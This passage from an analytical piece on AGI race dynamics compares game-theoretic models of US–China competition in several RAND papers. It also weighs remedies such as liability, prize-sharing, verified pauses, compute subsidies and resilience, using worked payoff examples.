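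Root (2026) is more pessimistic in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Both states carry out sabotage in this equilibrium, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want it to remain a threat. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the situation less stable. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, repeated play can sustain restraint. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge when the model includes existential risks that build up over time, such as misalignment and misuse.

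Other RAND papers propose ways to promote stability without relying on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become more resilient and able to counter AI-enabled military capabilities, whatever course the race takes.

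Resilience reduces what a state loses by following. In Tan's example, if a follower would lose 50 by living under a winner, the advantage of leading is 110. For a state that could fully protect its independence, that advantage would fall to 70. Protection against the catastrophe itself doesn't reduce the advantage further, because a state with better defences loses less whether it leads or follows. Such protection does narrow the suicide region, by reducing D.

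### When only one side complies

The remedies differ in how much cooperation they need and how they fail without it.

| Remedy | Who must agree | What others must be able to see | If only one side complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Both players, or an authority over both | Whether a deployed system has a safety certificate | The rival can deploy first, but has less reason to hurry |
| Prize-sharing | Both players | The winner's gains and payments | The preemption threshold barely rises |
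| Verified pause | Both players | Computing power and training runs | The complying side loses its lead |
| Compute subsidy | One government or supplier | Who receives the computing power | A rival government may subsidise its own developer |
| Threat of sabotage | Nobody | How close the rival is to success | The side making the threat can still deploy first |
| Resilience | Nobody | Nothing | The resilient side still benefits |

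Liability can delay deployment even when it binds only one player. If one of Tan's players is bound by a liability of 1,000 and the other isn't, the bound player prefers to follow until V reaches 262.5. Its rival then has no reason to deploy at a loss. If V is certain to rise and π stays at 0.8, the rival can wait until V is just below 262.5 and gain about 100. The bound player ends up with −100, the same as if it had deployed at 12.5, so on these payoffs alone it loses nothing by binding itself. A state that feared living under its rival would still refuse to bind itself, because it would be giving up the race.

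One-sided sharing achieves much less. If only one player promises the follower 47.6% of the prize, the preemption threshold for both rises from 12.5 to just 23.9. That player gains less from leading, but it still gets nothing if its rival leads. The rival would get a share by following, but it would keep the whole prize by leading.

The best time to make an agreement also depends on the remedy. O'Keefe and colleagues want firms to sign a windfall clause before any of them has a serious prospect of earning the profits, because a likely winner has more to lose by signing. That favours an agreement while rivals are still roughly level. But a pause is easiest to police when one side is clearly behind and would need a long time to catch up. Rivals who wait for a clear gap so that a pause is easier to police may find that the frontrunner no longer wants to share its profits.
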